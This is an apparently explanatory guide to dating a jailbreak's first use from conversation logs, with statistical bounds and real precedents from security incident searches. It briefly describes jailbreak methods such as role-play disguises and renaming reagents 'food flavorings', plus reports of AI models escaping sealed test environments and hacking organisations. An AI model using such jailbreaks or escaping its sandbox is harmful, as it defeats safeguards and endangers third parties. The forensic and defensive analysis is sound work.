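Fernway's rate of one in 10,000 (0.01%) is an assumption, and published figures suggest it is optimistic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an Anthropic classifier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on a month of live traffic from December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries, down from 0.38% for the version Anthropic described a year earlier. Anthropic estimated that a narrower safeguard, which restricted the use of Fable 5 for developing advanced language models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

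These percentages include any real misuse that the classifiers caught, so the false-positive rates should be slightly lower. Fernway doesn't need to label any data to get the same kind of upper limit on its false-positive rate. It can divide the number of marks by the number of conversations searched.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared several ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, including probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity. The better detectors flagged between 0.1% and 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts. By contrast, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately broad classifiers that triggered in just under 5% of sessions.

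| Classifier | Share flagged | Marks at that rate in 1.12 billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Fernway's embedding search (assumed) | 0.01% | 112,000 |
| Fable 5 safeguard on language-model development, from Fortune | 0.03% | 336,000 |
| Weapons classifier, from Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% | 560,000 |
| Better cyberattack detectors, from Kramár and colleagues | 0.1–0.7% | 1.1–7.8 million |
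| All Fable 5 classifiers at launch, from Anthropic | Under 5% | Up to 56 million |

The comparison is rough because some of these rates are per query and others per session. Fernway also has an easier task than most of these classifiers, since it is looking for one method instead of every request on a dangerous subject. A rate of one in 10,000 is probably achievable for a narrow detector, but the team should run the search on a day of real traffic before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

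The rate of false marks also varies a lot between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which is much harder. If people mostly used Fernway's jailbreak to ask about chemicals, a few university chemistry departments might account for many of the false marks.

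### From 112,000 marks to a readable list

Fernway's language-model judge reads the 112,000 marked conversations next. If the judge lowers the overall false-positive rate to 1 in 100 million, about 11 false matches remain alongside the 180 real uses, and people can read all 191.

This would be hard for the judge, because it would have to reject 9,999 of every 10,000 innocent conversations it saw, and the embedding search has already picked out the ones that look most like the jailbreak. Kramár and colleagues found that the detectors that flagged under 1% of ordinary prompts flagged 5–14% of harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. At those rates, Fernway's judge would wrongly mark between 5,600 and 15,700 conversations.

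Checking the model's answers separately should remove most false matches, because someone who asks for a pirate with a catchphrase usually gets a harmless pirate story. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of the innocent conversations, and a grader that looks for prohibited material wrongly accepts one in 500 of those, 11 false matches remain. Close copies of the exploit should go straight to a person instead of the grader, because Fernway also wants to know about failed attempts.

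The calculation assumes that the judge and the grader make unrelated mistakes, but both might misjudge a scene from a novel in which a villain explains an invented poison. Using different kinds of software for the two jobs should help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks.

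Every filter also discards some real uses, and the 90% recall has to account for all these losses. If the embedding search finds 95% of the real uses, the judge and grader together must keep 95% of those. Making the judge stricter to shorten the reading list could easily lose the conversation that shows when the jailbreak was first used.

If the filters leave 5,600 false matches instead of 11, five reviewers could still read them in a week at two minutes each. But they would be opening thousands of innocent people's chats, which would be hard to justify for a minor jailbreak.

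### Matches that contain the real exploit

The 11 false marks are innocent prompts that have the same form as the jailbreak. Reviewers can usually recognise them quickly because both the request inside the role-play and the answer are ordinary. They tend to come from unrelated accounts and are spread over the whole month.

Fernway will also find conversations that contain the exploit but shouldn't count as a first use. These are in addition to the 191, and a better detector won't remove them, because they do match.

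The developer's own testers are likely to produce some of the oldest matches, because their job is to look for jailbreaks early. They can also produce a great many. Cunningham and colleagues recorded about 198,000 attempts against their final system, which yielded one serious vulnerability. If Fernway had run a campaign of that size in August, the test attempts would far outnumber its 200 true uses. Testers usually repeat the same few harmful questions, sometimes on model versions that the public can't use. Automated testing also leaves a recognisable pattern. In one of Anthropic's evaluations for Fable 5, an automated attacker kept trying for 400 turns and went back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. Logs of such a test would contain many conversations with the same beginning.

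Some testers don't have staff accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 mentions adversarial testing by crowd workers hired through outside platforms, and external evaluators who test different versions of the model. If one of Fernway's testers got the jailbreak to work on 10 August and understood what it was, Fernway has the wrong discovery date as well as an extra match.

Bounty hunters are easy to spot when they work from the programme's short list of questions. But the researcher who reported the jailbreak on 1 September must have tried drafts before that, perhaps on a personal account. Fernway should ask the researcher which accounts they used and when. Fernway may not know about other hunters, especially if its programme is open to anyone, because they only make themselves known when they submit something.

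Academics and outside evaluators often combine every harmful question in a test set with every jailbreak on a list. One of Anthropic's partners tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 this way. In the logs, this looks like several hundred requests, sent within a few hours, that differ only in the question and jailbreak used. Evaluators who aren't testing safety can set off safeguards too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

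Some people paste a jailbreak into a chatbot to have it explained or translated, and the model does so instead of obeying it. These conversations aren't uses of the jailbreak, but they can help date it. If someone pasted it into Fernway on 6 August to ask about it, it was already circulating by then. Reviewers should keep a separate list of such conversations.

The log of a failed attempt usually shows a refusal or a classifier score above the blocking threshold. A failed attempt can also end in a helpful answer, because a weaker model answers when a request triggers Fable 5's classifiers. A reviewer might mistake that answer for Fable 5's, so the log needs to record the model version for each answer as well as for the conversation.

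### Checking the account and the answer

Staff start the review by listing the accounts of employees, contractors, bounty hunters and known evaluators, and setting aside matches from those accounts. They shouldn't delete these matches, because an attacker may have stolen a tester's login, or a bounty hunter may have used the method for something other than the bounty.

Reviewers then check whether the answer was harmful. Anthropic's method of counting details needs a threshold for this. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. If that model's answer met 24 criteria, a logged answer would need to meet at least 12.

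Reviewers have to judge the prompt and the answer together. Attackers got one Claude model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and someone who read only the answer might have mistaken it for a recipe.

An answer can also be detailed but wrong, because disguising a request makes the model less accurate. Two jailbreaks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. It makes sense to count such an answer as a real use, since the jailbreak still got past the safeguards, and to consider the mistakes when rating severity.

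### Replaying old prompts

For the matches still in doubt, engineers can send the prompt again. They need both the model version named in the log and the safeguards of that date, because a replay on today's system could make an old failure look like a success. Safeguards can change a good deal under the same model name. Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new cyber classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a rewritten biology classifier that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. So a prompt sent to Fable 5 on 10 June, 10 July and 10 August went through three different sets of safeguards. In September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's newest cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests than before, partly because Anthropic now allowed users to look for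 software vulnerabilities.

Engineers should replay each prompt twice over, once in full and once with the exploit removed. If the model answers the bare request just as readily, the exploit achieved nothing. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single replay isn't enough. Fernway might get these results from 20 replays of each version:

| Conversation | Answered with the exploit | Answered without it | Decision |
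|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Failed attempt |
| 9 August | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Not a bypass, since the model gives this textbook answer anyway |
| 17 August | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | True use |

On these results, 17 August is the earliest confirmed match. If the model had refused the bare request, the 9 August conversation would have been harder to judge. It would have been a minor jailbreak by Anthropic's definition, and whether it counted would depend on Fernway's written rule.

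Engineers can use the same set-up to compare models. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic gave the tasks from their report to other models. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. That result lowers the severity of a use but doesn't change its date.

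A failed replay is weak evidence that the original attempt failed. If an exploit works once in 200 tries, there is a 90% chance that 20 replays will all fail. When the log contains a harmful answer from the right model, reviewers should count the attempt as a success even if every replay fails. Replays also can't reliably reproduce a conversation in which the model searched the web, because the pages may have changed. If Fernway no longer has the classifier it ran in August, the stored score is the best substitute for rerunning it.

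Engineers should run the replays from a labelled test account. Otherwise the next search will find them and somebody will have to work out who sent them.

### Two reviewers and a written standard

Two people should judge each remaining match separately, by answering the same written questions:

1. Does the prompt have the features that the rule for first use requires?
2. Was the user using the exploit, or quoting it?
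3. Does the answer contain material that the rule counts as prohibited?
4. Did a model version covered by the rule write that answer?
5. Is there any sign that the user was a tester or researcher?

The standard should describe near misses as carefully as true uses. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, it described the harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Fernway's standard could list as near misses the pirate with a catchphrase, the user who wants the prompt translated, and the answer any textbook would give.

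Reviewers shouldn't see the matches' dates, because they may know which answer would embarrass the company. But Fernway needs them to start with the oldest matches, since those determine the date of first use. A coordinator can give them the oldest 20 in random order with the dates removed, then move on to later matches to find out who else used the method. The engineer who runs the replays has to know the dates, so they shouldn't be a reviewer.

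High agreement between the reviewers may not show that they are judging carefully. If 180 of 191 matches are real, two people who approve everything will agree every time and be right about 94% of them. The coordinator can check for careless approval by mixing in 20 conversations that Fernway already knows are false matches, such as its own staff's pirate stories. A reviewer who approves several of those needs to reread the standard and start again.

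When the two reviewers disagree, a third person decides, and Fernway keeps all three opinions on file. If the oldest candidate is still in doubt, Fernway should report that candidate's date as disputed and also give the date of the oldest match that both reviewers accepted.

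## Estimating the date of first use from the matches

Fernway's reviewers have confirmed 180 uses of the jailbreak, the oldest from 09:12 on 17 August. The jailbreak was therefore first used on or before that day, and Fernway's monitoring missed it for at least 15 days. The first use may have been earlier, in a conversation that Fernway no longer has or that the detector missed.

People misread these dates when the "at least" is missing. In July 2026 Anthropic checked its stored cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the review covered more than 141,000 runs and found three incidents. Anthropic wrote that "The earliest incidents date to April". A letter to the company, published by the office of US Representative Casar,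 then described the earliest incident as having gone "undetected for roughly three months". *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. If Anthropic had written "the earliest incidents found so far", its statement would still have been true in August.

### Bounds from the other side

Nobody can jailbreak a model before getting access to it, so the model's release date limits how early first use can be. Suppose Fernway's written rule covers only version 3.2, which the company released to the public on 20 July. If the rule excludes the company's own testers and nobody else had early access, first use came between 20 July and 17 August.

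| Evidence | Date | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of Fernway 3.2 | 20 July | No use before this date |
| Oldest surviving conversations | 4 August | Nothing about first use |
| Refused attempt in Portuguese | 4 August | Somebody already had a version of the method |
| Earliest confirmed match | 17 August | Use began on or before this date |

Fernway has no conversations from the first 15 days of that interval, 20 July to 3 August. The refused attempt makes it more plausible that somebody succeeded before 17 August, but it can't change either bound.

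When a developer discovers a jailbreak soon after a release, the earliest and latest possible dates of first use may be so close that a search hardly matters. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government knew of the Amazon researchers' bypass by 12 June, so the first use on the public model came within about three days of the release. But older models could do the same tasks, and somebody may have sent them similar prompts months earlier. If the written rule covers those models, Fable 5's release date is no longer the earliest possible date.

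A safeguard's launch date can give a later lower bound on first use than the model's release date. A method that works by fooling a particular classifier can't have done so before the developer switched that classifier on. If Fernway had added the relevant classifier on 10 August, first use would fall between 10 and 17 August. The deleted conversations from July wouldn't matter, because even if someone had typed the same prompt then, there would have been no classifier for it to get past.

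This date can differ between groups of users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but didn't run its classifiers on traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms. For a jailbreak that defeats only the classifiers, the earliest possible date of first use is May 2025 for ordinary users and April 2026 for these contractors.

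### The chance of an earlier missed use

Fernway can also estimate how likely it is that the search missed an earlier use within the searchable period. Let p be the probability that the search finds any given use. A use has to be in the stored part of the traffic, and the detector then has to mark it, so:

p = coverage × recall = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The search finds the first use with probability p = 0.72, and in that case the earliest match is the first use. There is a 1 − p, or 28%, chance that the search has missed at least one use before the earliest match.

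The exact figure is slightly lower because Fernway knows that the search found something. With N uses in total, the chance is 1 − p / (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ). The correction is too small to matter for the roughly 250 uses in Fernway's full traffic, but with only two uses it would lower 28% to 22%.

A recall of 0.9 is probably too high for the earliest uses, which tend to be cruder than the reported prompt. If the detector's recall on such variants is 0.3, then p = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the chance that the search missed an earlier use is 76%. The probability of exactly k missed uses before the first one found is p(1 − p)ᵏ, which gives the rest of this table.

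| | Recall 0.9 (p = 0.72) | Recall 0.3 (p = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one earlier missed use | 28% | 76% |
| Average number of earlier missed uses | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 95% limit on earlier missed uses | 2 | 10 |

So Fernway needs to measure recall on early drafts separately. An engineer who quotes 28% because the detector does well on copies of the reported prompt could be wrong by a factor of nearly three.

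A missed use may matter little if it came only a few hours before the first match. When use is steady, the average delay between the first use and the first match is (1 − p) times the average gap between matches. If Fernway's first few matches came two days apart, the delay would average about 13 hours at p = 0.72 and a day and a half at p = 0.24. Both figures are probably too low, because use tends to be less frequent at the start.

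### When one user accounts for many uses

The calculation assumes that the search finds or misses each use independently. That assumption fails when a single cause hides a whole group of uses.

If an attacker works entirely through a ZDR customer and uses the jailbreak 50 times, the formula gives a 0.28⁵⁰ chance that the search misses all 50 uses, which is effectively zero. The actual chance is 100%, because Fernway stored none of those conversations. If Fernway doesn't know which customer the attacker is using, and 20% of traffic has ZDR, a fair estimate before the search is a 20% chance of missing all 50, and a better detector can't lower it.

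The same thing happens with wording. If an attacker always pastes the same Portuguese translation, the detector will either find him easily or miss him every time, depending on whether it handles Portuguese, so his fiftieth use adds almost nothing to the chance of finding him.

Ecologists have this problem when they try to establish that an animal is absent from a site. *Using historical dip net data to infer absence of flatwoods salamanders* found that repeating surveys within a single year couldn't make surveyors confident of detecting the larvae more than 95% of the time, because the larvae are nearly impossible to find in a drought year. Median detection reached 99% after six surveys, but the lower bound was still below 90% after ten. Moore, McCarthy and colleagues (2014), in *The Optimal Number of Surveys when Detectability Varies*, point out that the usual methods for handling imperfect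 detection don't allow for this kind of variation. Just as the surveyors need to survey in another year, Fernway needs another kind of detector or another source of records, because running the same detector again doesn't help.

Fernway can partly correct for this by counting users instead of uses. If each user's conversations are found or missed together, p is about 0.72 per user, and there is a 28% chance that someone else used the jailbreak before the earliest user found. But a missed user may have been active for weeks, so the delay could be much longer than 13 hours. Users also aren't fully independent, since people in one forum share prompts.

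Once reviewers confirm a match, they should have the judge read all of that account's conversations in the searchable period, because the detector may have missed the same person's first clumsy attempts. At least for accounts the search has already found, this improves recall of the earliest uses, which determine the estimated date.

### When the search finds nothing

Even if the search had produced no confirmed uses, Fernway couldn't have concluded that nobody used the jailbreak before 1 September, because the search misses some uses.

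The right calculation is the chance that the search would miss everything if there had been N uses, which is (1 − p)ᴺ. *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians* rearranges this to find how many surveys are needed before inferring that a species is absent:

N = log(1 − CL) / log(1 − p)

CL is the confidence level, such as 0.95. For Fernway, N is the number of uses instead of the number of surveys. At p = 0.72 the formula gives 2.4, which rounds up to 3, and at p = 0.24 it gives 10.9, which rounds up to 11.

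| Actual number of uses | Chance of finding none at p = 0.72 | Chance of finding none at p = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 76% |
| 2 | 8% | 58% |
| 3 | 2% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 11 | Under 0.001% | 4.9% |

An empty search therefore rules out three or more uses with 95% confidence if recall is 0.9, but only eleven or more if recall is 0.3. No realistic search can rule out a single use, which is the case that matters most for a jailbreak that gives out weapons instructions. These limits also assume that the search finds or misses each use independently. A single attacker with zero data retention (ZDR) could have used the jailbreak a thousand times without any of those conversations being stored.

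Nor does an empty search rule out anything in the 15 days between the model's release and the oldest surviving record.

Even careful searches miss things. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* (Kodikara, Demirhan and colleagues, 2020) mentions a snail that nobody had recorded after 1997. Exhaustive surveys for the snail in 2005 and 2006 failed to find it, but it turned up in 2014.

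An empty result is more convincing if the same search also finds cases that staff already know about. After the January incident came to light, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity", which sensibly limits the claim to a level of severity.

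Finding four out of four is still weak evidence of high recall. If the scan caught only 47% of such incidents, it would find all four about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't quite rule out a recall that low. Fernway would need to find 29 test cases out of 29 to support a recall of at least 90% with the same confidence. Staff can plant these cases in a copy of the August logs, as long as the cases resemble early drafts and the people who built the detector haven't seen them.

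### Testing whether use began inside the searchable period

The calculations so far don't show whether use had already begun when Fernway's records start. Conservation biologists face a similar question when nobody has seen a species for decades and they need to know whether the gap is long enough to conclude that it is extinct. The statistician Andrew Solow published a test for this in 1993, and it also works for a jailbreak if we count time backwards from the discovery.

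Say Fernway learns of a second, rarer jailbreak on 1 September, and a search of the same 28 days finds twelve confirmed uses. The oldest is from 13 August, 19 days before the discovery, and the nine days before that are empty. Smith and Solow, in *Missing and presumed lost*, give the formula for the test, which in this case is:

(t / T)ⁿ = (19 / 28)¹² ≈ 0.0095

The searchable period is the 28 days from 4 August, and the oldest of the twelve matches is 19 days old. If people had been using the jailbreak at a steady rate since before 4 August, each match would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the 28 days. The chance that one match falls in the last 19 days would be 19/28, or 68%, and the chance that all twelve do would be about 1%. Steady use since before 4 August is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of matches in the first nine days, and use probably began within the period.

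The 1% is the chance of such a long gap if the jailbreak was already in use. The chance that it was already in use also depends on the base rate, as it did for the detector's marks. Here the base rate depends on things like how long the model had been public.

Fernway doesn't need to know its coverage or recall for this test, provided that neither changed during the period. A detector that misses most uses reduces the matches evenly across the period instead of creating a gap, but having fewer matches makes the test weaker. At p = 0.24 instead of 0.72, Fernway would expect to find only four of these uses, and (19/28)⁴ is 21%, which is too high to count as evidence.

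The same assumption gives an estimate of when use began. *Examining the Extinction of the Barbary Lion* notes that the last sighting of a species "rarely corresponds to the true extinction date" and, assuming steady sightings, calculates an expected date and an upper bound. For the jailbreak, the expected start is 19 × 13/12 = 20.6 days before discovery, on 11 August. The 95% bound is 19 / 0.05^(1/12) = 24.4 days before discovery, on 7 August. Both dates are after the start of Fernway's records, as expected if the test is right.

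Some care is needed in choosing n and T:

- Matches have to be independent. McCrea, Cheale and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, advise that several sightings on the same date at the same place may count as one. If Fernway's twelve uses came from only five accounts, it should count each account's first use, and the result rises from 1% to (19/28)⁵, or 14%.
- The end of the period has to come from something other than the matches. An outside researcher reported this jailbreak, so all twelve count. If Fernway had discovered the jailbreak by noticing the newest use, that use would fix the end of the period, and n would be 11. Smith and Solow did this with the Caribbean monk seal, which people saw in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. They started the clock at the 1915 sighting and left it out of the count. Caley and Barry (2014), in *Quantifying Extinction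 Probabilities from Sighting Records*, kept the first sighting of foxes in Tasmania because they had separate evidence of when the foxes arrived.
- T should include only the time when people could use the model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. In a 30-day record ending on 7 July, there were only about ten days on which anybody could have jailbroken it.

### Why growing use breaks the test

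People rarely use a jailbreak at a steady rate. One person finds it, a few others copy it, and then it appears on a forum. Because use grows gradually before the discovery, people may have been using the jailbreak occasionally during the nine days without matches at the start.

Fernway's first jailbreak is an extreme case. It had 180 matches, the oldest 15 days before discovery. If use had been steady throughout the period, the chance of finding no older match would be (15/28)¹⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁹. This shows that use wasn't steady, which Fernway already knew, but it doesn't prove that use began inside the period.

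Ecologists have the same difficulty with declining species, which are seen less often before they disappear. Solow (1993), in *Inferring extinction in a declining population*, calls the steady-rate test inappropriate for such species and derives one that assumes sightings fall off exponentially. The choice of test can change the conclusion. For the monk seal, Smith and Solow get 2.2% with a steady rate, which conventionally counts as evidence of extinction, and 17% with a declining one, which doesn't. They add that nothing in the seal's record suggests a decline before 1952, so assuming one is questionable there. For jailbreaks, growing use is a more natural assumption than a steady rate.

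The declining-rate test uses s, the sum of the matches' ages, as well as the age of the oldest:

result = F(t) / F(T), where F(x) = 1 − C(n,1)(1 − x/s)ⁿ⁻¹ + C(n,2)(1 − 2x/s)ⁿ⁻¹ − …

C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i matches out of n, and the sum stops before the term in brackets becomes negative. When most matches are recent, s is small, and under the test a long gap at the far end is likely even if use began before the records do. Here are two sets of twelve matches, both with the oldest at 19 days.

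| Days before discovery | s | Steady-use test | Growing-use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 19 | 123 | 1% | 4% |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 19 | 68 | 1% | 71% |

The steady-use test can't distinguish the two sets because it uses only the oldest match and the total. If the matches look like the first row, Fernway has reasonable evidence that use began after 4 August. If they look like the second, it has no such evidence and should use the release date of 20 July as its bound.

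The growing-use test is fairer but often inconclusive. Solow simulated how often it detects a real extinction. The mirrored version of this simulation describes a jailbreak with 15 matches that was first used exactly halfway through the searchable period. The test detects the late start 68% of the time if use grew by about two thirds between first use and discovery, but only 22% of the time if use grew about sevenfold. Fernway should expect an inconclusive result for popular jailbreaks, because those are the ones whose use grows.

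Other methods don't assume a particular pattern of growth. *Dating first cases of COVID-19* (Roberts, Rossman and Jarić, 2021) reversed a method for dating extinctions in the same way, to estimate when the disease reached each country. The method uses only the five to ten earliest days with a reported case, and counts days instead of cases because cases on the same day may be related. For China, it gave an estimated first case on 17 November 2019, with a 95% limit of 4 October.

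Their results for Europe show that the method can date the first case too late. For France, it gave a first case on 19 January 2020 and a limit of 4 January, but doctors who went back through hospital records had identified a patient from 27 December. In Italy, Roberts and colleagues removed one case from 31 January because a statistical test marked it as too early to belong with the rest. This moved the estimate from 1 January to 20 February, although the earlier date fits better with traces of the virus in Italian waste water from 18 December.

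Removing an isolated early case makes sense when dating the main outbreak, but a search for first use is meant to find such cases. Fernway should never discard a confirmed match for being much older than the others. It can report both the date of the earliest confirmed match and the date when use started to climb.

If Fernway has a good idea of how fast use grew, it could also work backwards from a model of that growth. *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* (Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues, 2024) does this for epidemics by estimating the delay from the first infection to the Nth reported case. I would trust this method less for jailbreaks, because a single forum post can multiply use overnight.

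With this many methods, an analyst could try each and report the most favorable date. McCrea and colleagues advise against running several on the same case, and recommend choosing one based on how the sightings came about. Fernway should name its method in the same document as the rule for first use, before anyone sees the matches.

### Matches at the far edge of the records

If instead five of the second jailbreak's twelve matches came from 4 and 5 August, the first two days of the records, the oldest would be nearly 28 days old and the steady-use test would give a result close to 100%. Use would almost certainly have begun before the records did, and the earliest match would date from 4 August only because Fernway froze deletion on 3 September.

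In that case Fernway can't estimate a start date from these records. It can only give 20 July as the earliest possible date and 4 August as the latest. It can also look for older records, such as chats that customers saved in a product. The analysts should also reread the matches from those two days, because a batch of false matches can produce the same pattern.

### Wording the result

The report should state the bound, the period searched, the coverage, the recall and the main assumption together, so that nobody can quote the date without them. For Fernway's first jailbreak, the sentence could be:

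> Someone used this jailbreak on Fernway 3.2 on or before 17 August, the date of the earliest confirmed match. The search covered stored conversations from 4 to 31 August, which include 80% of traffic in that period. It had an estimated recall of 90%, assuming that early versions were as easy to detect as the reported one.

A second sentence should give the consequence of that assumption:

The chance that the search missed an earlier use in the same period is about 28%, or 76% if recall on early versions was only 30%. Fernway also has no records from 20 July, when it released the model, to 3 August.

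## What past searches of old records have found

Fernway is invented, but investigators have run real searches of this kind since at least 2012, mostly in computer security. After someone discovers a software flaw, investigators search old records to find out whether attackers knew about it first. AI developers have searched their own records too, but their searches described below looked for AI agents that had broken into other people's systems.

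### Antivirus records

A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw before the flaw is public. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a search for such attacks in the records of the antivirus company Symantec. One set of records listed 225 million detections of known threats between December 2009 and August 2011. The other listed programs customers had downloaded since February 2008, harmful or not, in 32 billion reports on about 300 million different files.

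Neither set was enough alone. Antivirus software detects only the threats it already knows, so the detections couldn't reveal an attack that nobody had recognised at the time. The download records did include such attacks, but gave no sign of which files were harmful. The researchers therefore combined the two:

1. They took a list of publicly known flaws and looked up which viruses and worms exploited each one.
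2. They removed generic names, such as "Trojan horse", by hand.
3. They searched the detections for the remaining names and noted the hash of every file, which identifies that exact file.
4. They looked up the hashes in the download records. If anyone had downloaded one of the files before the flaw became public, they counted a zero-day attack.

*Before We Knew It*, a 2012 study of download records from 11 million computers, found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to zero-day attacks. The earliest download of a file exploiting each flaw came between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. Fifteen of the flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

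Bilge and Dumitras warn that the durations are best read as lower bounds. The download records began in February 2008, so no attack on the three flaws disclosed that year could appear to last more than eleven months. The 30-month attack used a flaw that became public on 17 July 2010, about 29 months after the records began. Its earliest match must come from the very start of the records, and the attack may have begun long before.

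The average could also be too high for zero-day attacks in general. An attack that lasted two years had more chances to reach a Symantec customer than one that lasted a week, so the search probably missed more of the short ones.

Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-day flaws over the same four years, and the search found at most seven of them, or 16%. Those it missed included flaws used in attacks through websites, in attacks on a few chosen targets, and by malware that changes its file with each copy. An exact hash can't match a changed file, just as Fernway's exact-text search couldn't find a reworded prompt. But the search also found 11 flaws that the analysts had missed, so it was worth running alongside their work.

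The 312 days are counted up to public disclosure. The software's maker may have known about a flaw earlier, but Bilge and Dumitras say that usually nobody can establish when it found out. An AI developer dating a jailbreak, by contrast, knows roughly when its own staff learned of it.

After each flaw was disclosed, attackers produced between 183 and 85,000 more malware variants a day to exploit it. The researchers doubt that repackaging the same files explains all of that growth. A developer should expect a similar jump in a jailbreak's use if somebody posts the method publicly, and should expect to find very little use before then.

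### Recorded network traffic and Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt connections. An attacker could send a very short message labeled as a long one, and the server would pad its reply with up to 64 kilobytes of its own memory, which might include passwords. A Google employee found the flaw on 21 March 2014, the security firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April, and the OpenSSL project announced it on 7 April.

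Ordinary server logs did not help find earlier attacks. Netresec's *PCAP or it didn't happen* quotes a warning from the website devoted to the flaw that an attack left no trace in those logs. Only people who had recorded their full network traffic could search for past attacks.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, used recordings from three research networks in California and from a decoy server that a colleague of theirs ran on Amazon's cloud. OpenSSL first shipped with the flaw on 14 March 2012, so an attack could have happened on any of the 755 days from then to 7 April 2014. The recordings covered less than a third of those days.

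| Network | Traffic kept | Days covered, out of 755 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | February–March 2012, February–March 2013, and from 23 January 2014 | 152 |
| National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center | From February 2014 | 66 |
| International Computer Science Institute | From April 2014 | 7 |
| Decoy server | From November 2013 | Up to 158 |
| All four together | | Up to 235 |

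The researchers extended a traffic-analysis program to recognise Heartbleed messages. When a message was encrypted, they could see only its type and size, so they also counted any message of this type sent before a connection had carried real data. They manually inspected traffic from before the announcement to check that legitimate software never sends one so early.

The detector found no attempt up to 7 April 2014. It found the first at 15:18 UTC on 8 April, about 21 and a half hours after the announcement, and had found 5,948 by the end of the month. Those later detections show the detector worked on real attacks.

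Durumeric and colleagues conclude only that nobody scanned widely for vulnerable servers during the periods they could search. That caution is justified, since even after the announcement most attackers probed only one of the networks. Of the 201 sources that attacked the decoy server, only 11 also probed the International Computer Science Institute. An attacker in 2013 interested in one particular company could easily have avoided all four networks.

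In the week of the announcement, however, the news site Ars Technica reported two possible records of earlier attacks, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, looked into them. One may have been a false match, because a security firm's scanning software could have produced it and one of the source addresses belonged to that firm.

The other came from Terrence Koeman, who had kept network traffic from November 2013 on magnetic tape in a vault. He found a message with the same bytes as the demonstration attack that circulated in April 2014. EFF traced the sender's addresses to a network of computers that had been trying to record conversations across several chat services, and thought such recording made more sense for an intelligence agency than for ordinary criminals.

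The matching bytes are good evidence but not conclusive. The message is only eight bytes long and the protocol fixes most of them, so two people could write the same one independently. Koeman's records also covered only incoming traffic, so they show at most an attempt, not whether his server leaked any data.

EFF asked other network operators to look for the same pattern in their own recordings. The decoy server's recordings also start in November 2013 and contain no such attempt, but computers that were monitoring chat services had little reason to visit it. If Koeman's match is real, the earliest attempt dates from November 2013. On the networks that Durumeric and colleagues searched, the earliest dates from 8 April 2014. Settling the question would take a second recording from November 2013, not a better detector.

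### Web requests and Log4Shell

The Log4Shell flaw was in Log4j, a program that many servers use to write their logs. If an attacker got a server to log a certain line of text, Log4j would contact an address the attacker chose and could run code from it. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, could search its recorded requests for that text.

A post on Twitter made the Log4Shell flaw public on 9 December 2021 at 14:25 UTC. Two days later Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the earliest evidence his company had found "so far" of an attack was from 04:36:50 on 1 December. Cisco's security team had seen its first attack on 2 December. The Record's headline, *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021), omits Prince's "so far", although the article quotes him in full.

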